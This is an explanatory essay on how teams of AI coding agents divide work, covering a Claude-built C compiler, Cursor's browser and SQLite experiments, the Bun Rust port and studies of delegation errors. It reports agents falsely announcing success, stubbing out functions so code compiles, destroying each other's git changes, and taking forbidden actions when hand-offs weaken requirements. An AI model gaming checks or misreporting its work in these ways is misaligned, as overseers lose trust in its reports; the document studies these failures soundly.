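A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C language. He works at Anthropic and ran the project to test what the company's models could barely do.

No orchestrator split the job. Every session began with the same prompt, which described the overall problem and told Claude to break it into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and keep going. When a session ended, a loop started another in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the project.

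An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the version-control tool that combined their work, forced the second to choose another. After finishing its task, an agent merged the other agents' changes with its own, uploaded the result and removed its claim.

Each new session started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini had the agents maintain detailed README and progress files showing the project's current state. Agents that got stuck on a bug often kept a list of approaches that had failed. A fresh Claude Code subagent would need such a list in its brief.

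Claude usually picked the "next most obvious" problem, and as long as many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. A failing test defines what result an agent should produce and when it should stop. But a flawed test can mislead every agent at once, and Carlini warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect or Claude will solve the wrong problem. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around them.

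He also designed the test output for a reader with a limited context window. The tests printed a few lines at most and saved the details in a log, with the word ERROR and the reason on one line so that an agent could search for it. Claude would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something. Samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests.

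### When every agent met the same bug

Once the compiler passed 99% of its test suite, each agent took a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, and tried to get it to compile. The agents then moved on to the Linux kernel and got stuck, because compiling it was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. Claiming tasks presumably didn't help because there was only one to claim.

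Carlini divided the work again using GCC, an established C compiler. A new test script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the script could narrow down the cause by switching some of the files in that share to GCC. This let each agent fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required another method.

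An orchestrator would have struggled to write 16 useful briefs at this point, because nobody knew which files would expose a bug. The subtasks and the evidence for each one came from the comparison with GCC.

### Fifty lines per session

The agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions to write 100,000 lines of code. That averages about 50 lines per session, or roughly a page, which seems like a tiny subtask.

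The average of 50 lines per session understates the work because it counts only the code that survived. The agents produced 140 million output tokens, or about 70,000 per session. At roughly ten tokens per line, 50 lines come to 500 tokens, less than 1% of that. The rest went into reasoning, tool calls, documentation, and code that an agent later replaced. An agent might have spent hours on a kernel bug and changed one line. Carlini also had one agent merge duplicate code, which shortens the project when done well. The average also doesn't show whether a few sessions produced thousands of lines each while most produced almost none.

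The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, though on one of them it called GCC for part of the start-up code. Its own assembler and linker, which carry out the last steps of producing a program, were still buggy. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke existing ones. Carlini thinks the Rust code is reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

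Yan's objection fits this project well. The project had thousands of tests and a correct compiler to compare against, and progress stalled when the existing tests no longer divided the work. But a checkable criterion wasn't always enough. The speed of compiled programs is easy to measure, and Carlini put an agent in charge of producing efficient code, yet the output of the project's compiler with every optimisation on was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off.

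### How Cursor's first arrangements failed

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, tried to build a web browser from scratch. It first used a single agent, which lost track of its work and kept announcing success too early. Wilson Lin, who ran the project, then tried several ways of organising a team of agents. Lin describes the project briefly in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and more fully in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

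| Arrangement | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Equal agents that claim tasks in one shared file | Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and avoided hard tasks |
| A planner, then an executor that directs workers, then a judge | Everyone waited for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change midway |
| One executor that plans and directs continuously | It had too many roles, stopped starting agents and claimed to have finished early |

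Cursor's first arrangement was close to the one that worked for Carlini, but its 20 agents slowed to the throughput of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to a shared file. Carlini's agents wrote a separate file for each task, so they didn't have to take turns. They also ran on a different model and had a different job. Even after Cursor removed the locks, its agents tended to make small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the difficult parts. Carlini's failing tests may have made difficult work harder to avoid, though neither he nor Cursor tested this.

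### What a browser worker knew

In the design that Cursor kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It creates specific tasks and can hand an area of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Workers take the tasks. Each has its own copy of the project, has no information about the larger system and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it writes one hand-off for the planner that requested the task.

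The browser worker looks like Ought's ideal of a worker who doesn't know the big picture, except that it can read the whole project, so it doesn't need an explanation of how the existing code works. Lin doesn't quote any of the tasks, so we can't tell how long the briefs were. The whole system made about 10 million tool calls in a week and peaked at around 1,000 commits (saved changes) per hour, which comes to an average of at least 60 tool calls per commit, including the planners' calls. A comparison subtask in Anthropic's Research takes 10 to 15 calls. One browser task may have taken several commits.

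In the hand-off, the worker reports concerns, surprises and departures from the task along with the result, so the planner can learn things it didn't know when it wrote the brief. Yan found that child Devins don't pass on such discoveries by default, and Cursor made reporting them part of the procedure.

Cursor also found that the agents worked better when it tolerated some mistakes. At first, it required every commit to be free of errors, so one small mistake could stop everyone. Many agents would abandon their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way, much as Carlini's agents did on the kernel. Cursor dropped the requirement and relied on an agent to fix each error soon afterwards. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady, but gives no figures.

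#### Faults in the original instructions

The more serious faults came from what Cursor had told the system as a whole. Lin traces several of them to vague or missing instructions:

- The instruction to implement web standards didn't set priorities, so agents worked on obscure features that few sites use.
- Nobody had said that the browser should be reasonably fast. Cursor had to add explicit instructions and time limits.
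- Agents used existing software libraries even though Cursor had asked for a browser from scratch. In a later run, Cursor listed the libraries they couldn't use, which solved the problem.
- The first version had an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser.

A worker couldn't have found any of this in the code, because the code left it out too. The vague brief passed through every planner to hundreds of workers, whereas with one subagent it would have spoiled only one subtask. Lin also found that a planner told to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, while "Generate 20-100 tasks" led to much more ambitious plans.

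Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents*, by the pseudonymous critic embedding-shape, argued that Cursor had implied success without enough evidence. Lin later conceded that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

Yan's objection is weaker here, because a browser has no single simple test of success. Standards define how a page should behave, but they don't determine which features matter most or how fast the browser must be. The browser's problems are still good evidence for his broader point, since they were worst where Cursor needed to supply judgement but hadn't done so.

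### Porting Bun one file at a time

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move all 535,496 lines to Rust. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was reporting on his employer's product.

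Before any agent wrote code, Sumner decided that the team would convert everything at once and that the Rust would follow the Zig as closely as possible, with improvements left for later. This settled thousands of choices that separate agents might have made differently. The agents could take their style from the old program, whereas the two subagents in the Flappy Bird example produced clashing work because nobody had chosen a style.

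Sumner then spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide, `PORTING.md`. A separate group of agents studied how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table, `LIFETIMES.tsv`. Rust requires this information, and Zig code often leaves it out. Other agents checked both files, and Sumner read them too.

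After a trial with three files, a script assigned each of the 1,448 files to its own implementer. The average file has about 370 lines, far more than the 50 lines in the compiler project, but each subtask was mostly translation. Each implementer had the old file and the two shared documents. Two reviewers then looked for mistakes, and another agent applied their corrections.

About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to destroy each other's work. One ran a git command that set aside uncommitted changes, another brought them back, and then one ran a command to discard all changes. Sumner barred the agents from using git except to commit a specific file, and from running cargo, Rust's build tool, or any other slow command. He also split the work among four copies of the project, with 16 agents in each.

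These rules were needed because the implementers shared a workspace. An implementer with a perfect brief for translating its own file could still have caused the problem. Sumner put the fix into the script, so every later agent received it.

The project's one engineer ran about 50 scripted workflows and spent most of the 11 days watching them. Whenever he found a recurring mistake, he changed the script instead of correcting the code by hand.

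### Sixteen thousand errors as a to-do list

The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. None of the code worked at that point. The agents hadn't been able to compile it, and some problems weren't visible from any single file.

The hardest of these concerned the program's structure. Sumner wanted to split it into about 100 packages, called crates, but many parts depended on each other in circles, which Rust doesn't allow between crates. No agent working on one file could decide where the shared code should go. Sumner had one workflow decide this for the whole project and write down the decisions, and a second workflow carry them out.

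The Rust compiler could then report about 16,000 errors (The Pragmatic Engineer gives 1,600). A script sorted them by crate and file, and 64 agents worked through the list. Each error message includes the file, the line and the fault, details that make up much of what had to be written into the discount-test brief.

Agents can't tell from the messages what counts as an acceptable fix, though. When Sumner asked them to get all the crates to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but broke the program. Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

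Finally, the agents worked through Bun's test suite, which has over a million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, so they worked for the Rust version without changes. In the first full run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Some tests read and wrote gigabytes to disk or started about 10,000 processes. Asking agents to be careful wasn't enough, so Sumner had the operating system limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

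#### Mistakes that looked correct

Each reviewer in the port saw the changed code but not the implementer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Reviewers caught serious mistakes in code that compiled cleanly. In one case, the program passed on a piece of memory for later use and then immediately freed it.

Sumner reports 19 known regressions that got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a line that checks a result also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust removes the equivalent line from the version users get, so the file was never added. This mistake was hard to see because the port copied the original code closely, which had also made the job easy to divide.

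Another regression came from a failed hand-off. An agent set a storage limit to 64 as a placeholder, where the original was 2,048 or more, and left a comment that a later phase should put in the real value. The placeholder stayed, and real projects ran into the limit. The comment was in the right file, but apparently no later task sent anyone to act on it, and no test needed more than 64.

About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where Rust's compiler allows operations whose memory safety it can't check. Sumner expects this share to fall as the team moves away from a literal copy of the Zig code. In a critical reply, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Zig's creator Andrew Kelley says that Sumner's early habit of rushing into hard problems had led to "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". This is a judgement on Sumner's earlier work, not evidence about the port.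 AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port because of its careful procedure.

Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. Sumner says that Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a Bun version number that hadn't been officially released yet. Yan's objection fits Bun even better than the compiler, since the agents had a huge test suite and a working original. But Bun is a real product with more than 22 million downloads a month. A simple criterion may be rare for new software but fairly common when a team rewrites an old program that has good tests.

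### A database built without the tests

Cursor later ran an experiment that comes closer to testing Yan's objection. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the company had its old system and an improved one each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, the internet or the test suite Cursor used for grading, and they didn't know the suite existed.

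After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models. All four versions later reached 100%. Agents evidently don't always need to see the tests if they have an exact enough description. But this case is unusually favourable, because few projects start with 835 pages of precise documentation, and the models had very likely seen SQLite's public code in training.

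The old system's main coordination problem was that planners who didn't know about each other built the same thing twice. In the new one, planners must make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no question is decided in more than one area. They record decisions in shared documents. Agents also keep a short guide to surprises they have met, and every new agent receives it as standing context.

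An agent with good reason to change central code can do so and leave a comment explaining why. All code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that hits one of these errors finds the comment and adapts its own part. The discovery reaches the agents that need it without anyone having to identify them.

The table compares the two systems with Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker. Cursor stopped the old run before it reached two hours.

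| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Crates | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

Cursor changed many things at once, including the version-control software, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better planning.

Clear planning may also save work for the worker models. With the same cheap worker model, Claude Fable 5 used far fewer tokens for planning than Claude Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's workers. Fable 5 may have left more for the workers to figure out, though Lin doesn't examine the briefs.

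With Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. The test scores don't reflect this difference, which would matter a great deal to a developer maintaining the database.

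## Two experiments that trace errors to the brief

When a multi-agent system gives a wrong answer, it's usually hard to tell whether the brief, the subagent's work or the final summary caused it. Two experiments from November 2026 trace some errors to the brief by comparing the information the orchestrator had with what it wrote. In the first, orchestrators added false details to their briefs. In the second, they left out a detail the subagent couldn't work without.

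### Looking up facts, alone or through subagents

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models short lists of facts to find. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, and two with public weights, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B.

| Dataset | What one question asks for | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Release years of five books | 2014–2019 | 2026 |
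| Nobel Prizes | Ages of the one to three winners of a prize | 2014–2019 | 2025–2026 |
| GDP | Growth rates of four countries | 2019 | 2025 |
| Products | Launch years of four products | 2021 | 2026 |

The models may have learned the older facts in training. The newer ones became available only after the models' training data ended, so a model has to look them up. The facts in a list don't depend on each other, which should make this some of the easiest work to divide.

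Each model answered the questions in four set-ups:

- With no tools, it answered from memory.
- As a single agent, it searched the web and opened pages itself.
- With forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to send each part of the question to a subagent.
- With optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer parts from memory.

The subagents were fresh instances of the same model. They saw only the brief, and the orchestrator saw only their final answers.

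The subtasks were small. A subagent could make two searches and open three pages, for a total of five tool calls, compared with 10 to 15 for a comparison subtask in Anthropic's Research. But the orchestrator could start two subagents per fact, so the delegated set-ups could make up to twice as many searches as the single agent. A smaller search budget therefore can't explain their results.

| Set-up | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on newer facts |
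|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Delegation made little difference on older facts but lowered scores by 9 to 11 points on newer ones. Orchestrators did slightly worse when delegation was optional than when it was forced, perhaps because they answered 21% of items from memory. In one case, gpt-oss-120b answered from memory that *The Room on Rue Amélie* came out in 2021. When it had to delegate, it gave the correct year, 2018.

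The averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows accuracy on newer books and growth rates.

| Model | Books: alone | Books: forced | Books: optional | GDP: alone | GDP: forced | GDP: optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
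| Qwen3-30B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

GPT-5 was one of the best models when working alone, but it lost by far the most accuracy on GDP when forced to delegate. Across newer books, growth rates and Nobel Prizes, it accounts for about 70% of the net loss in accuracy. Claude did slightly better on GDP when it delegated, and Qwen gained up to 25 points on newer products. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since there were only 20 lists of newer books and 12 questions about newer Nobel Prizes, but GPT-5's drop on GDP is much too large to be noise.

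These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's S&P 500 example, in which the multi-agent system beat the single agent. The length of the lists may explain the difference. One agent can look up five books without filling its context window, so delegation could save little context space.

### A novel becomes a song

*The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez and also an older song by the band Lord Huron. GPT-5 had to find the novel's release year, but its brief to a subagent was to find the release year of "the song 'The Night We Met' by Lord Huron". The subagent returned 2015, which is correct for the song. Because this answer fit the brief, it would give the orchestrator no sign of the error.

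The subagents had to guess what Anthropic's semiconductor brief meant. Here, the orchestrator guessed and wrote its guess into the brief as a fact. If the brief had contained only the title, the subagent might have found and reported both works.

The user's request was also unclear. Stojanovska and colleagues quote it as "determine the release year for each of the following", followed by the titles. It didn't say that they were books. This would have been obvious if the list had included *The Hobbit* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, so splitting up the list may have removed the clue.

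Stojanovska and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it can be only partly right. The orchestrator had the whole list in its context window when it wrote "song", so the split can't have hidden the other titles from it. Those titles may not have helped much anyway. Each list covered a single year, so the other four books were also from 2026, and GPT-5, whose training data ends in September 2024, may not have recognised any of them.

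The split did hide the other titles from the subagent, along with the fact that the user had never mentioned a song. It probably also kept useful search results from the orchestrator. A single agent that looks up the first title and finds a novel can guess that the rest are novels. An orchestrator never sees the search results, and if it sends all five briefs at once, it has to write them before any search has run.

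Stojanovska and colleagues similarly argue that wrong assumptions do less harm to a single agent because it sees them alongside the search results. They did not try adding the word "books" to the request or copying the whole request into every brief, either of which would have been a direct test.

### How often the added details were right

To measure how common such errors were, Stojanovska and colleagues had a language model compare the first brief for each book with the user's request and pick out anything the orchestrator had added. For the single agent, it examined the first search query instead. The table shows how often the models were right when they added the type of work, such as "novel" or "film".

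| Model | Older: alone | Older: forced | Older: optional | Newer: alone | Newer: forced | Newer: optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 93% | 76% | 63% | 6% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 58% | 51% | 28% | 21% | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% | 69% | 81% | no figure | 22% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 64% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When GPT-5 delegated, its additions were usually right for older books and almost always wrong for newer ones. Orchestrators added authors to newer books less often, but every author they added was wrong.

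These percentages cover only the briefs that contained an added detail, so they don't show the share of all briefs that were wrong. A false detail also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Claude was wrong every time it added the type of work to a brief about a newer book, but its accuracy when delegating was still about 0.80. Either it rarely added this detail, or its subagents often found the book anyway.

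In other cases, subagents followed a false detail in the brief despite evidence against it. GPT-5 asked a subagent about the "most notable film or short film" called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel. The subagent found the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted that answer. Devin's managers can steer a child agent away from the right file in much the same way.

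A rule against adding anything would prevent these errors but would also remove helpful details. In one brief, the orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the subagent identify the right book. The orchestrator needs to add what it knows and omit its guesses, or at least label them.

The system prompt's instruction to make each subproblem "self-contained" may have made this harder. Ought required the same of its pieces, and builders often advise it. A bare title isn't self-contained, so the orchestrator has to add something. It can copy more of the user's request or supply a detail from memory, and either makes the brief look complete.

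### Failures that subagents don't report

Websites sometimes block automated programs. A single agent sees that it has been blocked and can try another site. When a subagent is blocked, the orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent reports it.

For one of the GDP questions, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website. The site blocked access, and the subagent didn't report this. The orchestrator then sent more requests that failed for the same reason.

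| | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page visits that a site refused | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Correct answers after a refusal | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Correct answers after a page without readable content | 60% | 50% | 45% |

The gap of about 20 points after a refusal is larger than the overall gap between the set-ups. But the refusals didn't all affect the same facts in each set-up, and some models may have run into more refusals than others, so unreported failures may explain only part of the 20-point gap.

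Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix this by telling subagents to report the address of every page they couldn't open. They tested the change on newer GDP figures.

| Model | Set-up | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | Optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 |

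GPT-5 improved by 8 to 9 points but remained far below the 0.89 it scored alone, and Qwen got worse by about the same amount. A second instruction, not to repeat a search in slightly different words, had no consistent effect. The share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

Orchestrators also sent 6% to 9% of tasks out again after a subagent had already answered correctly. In one case, a subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator put the year at 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Outright challenges to correct answers were rare, at 0.3% or less.

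All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may add fewer false details or recover better. In every set-up, the orchestrator and subagents used the same model, whereas many products pair a strong orchestrator with cheaper subagents.

### A missing field name

The second experiment used newer models and a longer job. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can build AI agents for a business. The orchestrator interviews a simulated customer to find out what the agent should do, then delegates the programming to a subagent. In one task, the finished agent has to review contracts for violations of company policy. The researchers work at the software company Uniphore and built the harness themselves.

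The orchestrator briefs the subagent through two text fields, `task` and `context`. The subagent sees only what the orchestrator writes there. Each call starts a new conversation, although files from earlier calls remain in the workspace.

The orchestrator's own system prompt contains part of the interface contract. It specifies that every document reaches the finished agent in an object with the fields `file_type`, `file_name` and `file_data`, the last of which holds the encoded document. The program can't read the document unless it uses the exact name `file_data`.

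In one build of the contract reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8 told its subagent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that looked for fields named `content`, `data` and `b64`. These guesses were sensible but all wrong, so the finished agent never saw the contracts. It still scored 0.37, compared with 0.50 for another build whose brief mentioned decoding the "file data", so the score alone might not reveal the failure.

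The harness instructed the orchestrator to "include relevant context" but also described the subagent as one that "handles implementation details". A field name is both relevant context and an implementation detail, so these instructions don't make clear that the orchestrator has to pass it to the subagent.

### Assigning each failure to a cause

Srivastava and colleagues checked 292 builds by seven models for two faults, and each check applied to three of the seven tasks. A build failed the first check, for reading incoming documents, if its code never mentioned `file_data`. It failed the second, for returning answers in the right format, if the benchmark rejected at least half its answers because of their format. The orchestrator had to learn the required response fields from the customer.

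They then searched the traces for the exact field names and assigned each failure to a cause.

| Did the orchestrator have the field name? | Did any brief contain it? | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Requirement never obtained |
| Yes | No | Hand-off loss |
| Yes | Yes | Faulty implementation |

They counted a case as faulty implementation if the orchestrator passed on the name only after the subagent had written the code, so the true number of hand-off losses may be higher than the count below.

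| Fault | Hand-off loss | Never obtained | Faulty implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't read documents | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Wrong response fields | 0 | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| Total | 29 | 19 | 6 | 54 |

Hand-off loss therefore caused 29 of the 54 failures involving these two parts of the interface contract, but most failures across all builds must have had other causes. The 29 losses affected 9.9% of the 292 builds, or 23% of the 126 builds that had to read documents, whereas 190 of the 287 builds in a separate analysis failed or scored poorly.

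The counts are also slightly inconsistent. A breakdown by model lists two more document failures in which the orchestrator had passed along the field name. Those two don't fit into the total of 54, and Srivastava and colleagues don't explain why.

Missing field names are only the easily measured part of hand-off loss. An orchestrator might also omit a company rule or something the customer said, but a text search can't reliably detect such omissions.

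The clean split between the two faults is partly a result of where the information came from. The orchestrator couldn't fail to obtain the document fields, because they were in its system prompt. It had to ask the customer about the response fields, and sometimes it didn't. But none of the response-field failures was a hand-off loss, so the orchestrator apparently passed on what it had learned from the customer more reliably than what was in its own instructions. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that it wrote as if the subagent had the same system prompt, much as Devin's managers write as if their child agents shared their machine.

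The wording of the task seems to matter a lot. Of the 29 losses, 24 were in the 42 contract-review builds, four were in the slide-making builds and one was in the customer-call builds. The customer-call task description repeats that the agent must decode `file_data`, whereas the contract-review description has no section on the interface. An orchestrator may be much more likely to pass on a detail that appears in the description of the job it is delegating.

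Contract reviewers with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. Weaker models lost the field more often and would probably have scored lower anyway, so the missing name may not account for the whole difference.

### Why the strongest models escaped

Each model built 18 agents that had to read documents.

| Model | Builds with a hand-off loss |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 18 |
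| Kimi K3 | 0 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 of 18 |

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that stronger models keep better track of important details during a long task. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and general ability doesn't predict the losses perfectly. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Kimi K3 on the benchmark overall, yet it lost the field four times and Kimi K3 never did. The samples are also small, so a model that lost the field in one build out of ten would still have about a 15% chance of completing 18 builds without losing it.

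Even the weakest model passed on the name or avoided the fault in most of its builds, so the two-field brief doesn't make the loss inevitable.

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also did the tasks in Claude Code or Codex, where they always read the documents. There, the agent that writes the code can read the interface contract from a file, which both removes the hand-off and supplies the exact text. The comparison therefore can't show which of the two prevents the fault.

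Two builds in those harnesses still failed because the agent never asked the customer for the response fields. A better brief can't fix this fault, which may also be the more harmful one. The best model, Opus 5, obtained 65% of the requirements from the customer, compared with 83% for human participants. When Srivastava and colleagues gave Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 all the requirements at the start, scores rose by about 7 to 20 points in four comparisons, though they didn't test whether this was more than normal variation between builds.

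### Which remedy fits which fault

A false detail and a missing detail call for different remedies.

| Remedy | Novel mistaken for a song | Missing field name | Refused page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the user's request into the brief | Might help | No, the user never mentioned the name | No |
| Give the subagent the original file | No, unless a file identifies the novel | Yes | No |
| Require the subagent to report failures | No, it did what the brief asked | Only if it tests the code on a real document | Sometimes |

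Copying a short user request into the brief adds little text. The subagent looking for *The Night We Met* would then have had the user's own wording, which gave five titles and didn't mention a song. It might still have followed the orchestrator's description, since the orchestrator could have had other grounds for calling the title a song.

The most direct fix for the missing field name is to pass the original file, which Srivastava and colleagues plan to do. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for mathematical proofs that already does this. Its orchestrator can attach a style guide, a list of statements known to be false, or notes from an earlier subagent that searched for useful results. The orchestrator still has to choose the right files, but it can't garble their contents by paraphrasing them.

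A file is especially useful when nobody knows yet which details will matter. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) argues that summaries include conclusions but omit observations that the writer couldn't yet interpret. It recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary.

Paraphrasing can also weaken a requirement without removing it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a document that an agent must not send without security approval. The hand-off still includes the approval, but only as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. The same thing would happen in the factory example if "never pays in advance" became "prefers not to pay in advance".

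Sun and colleagues tested several repairs on 64 hand-offs, most of them damaged, from such tasks. A full statement of the requirement specifies that the action must stop, what is missing, who can provide it and what to do in the meantime.

| Change | Agent recognised the requirement | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore the full statement | 99.2% | 0.0% |
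| Restore everything except the instruction to stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Tell the agent to check for authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

Restoring the full statement worked almost perfectly. The instruction to stop was the most important part, which suggests that a brief should state what the subagent must not do, even if it also explains why. Telling the agent to check for authorisation worked nearly as well, but it didn't repair the hand-off, so another agent without that instruction could make the same mistake. The tasks were artificial, and Sun and colleagues deliberately created conditions that would weaken the requirements, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in real products.

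Failure reports are the least dependable remedy, because the subagent has to realise that it has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents working alone on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in personal apps. In designs where the agent declares when it has finished, agents falsely claimed success in 75.8% of failures. A report may also never arrive. In one run described by Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, 18 of 20 subagents reached the deadline without reporting back, though five had already written code.

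The harness handles every page visit, so it could itself attach a list of refused pages to the subagent's final message. Stojanovska and colleagues tested only the instruction telling the subagent to report them.
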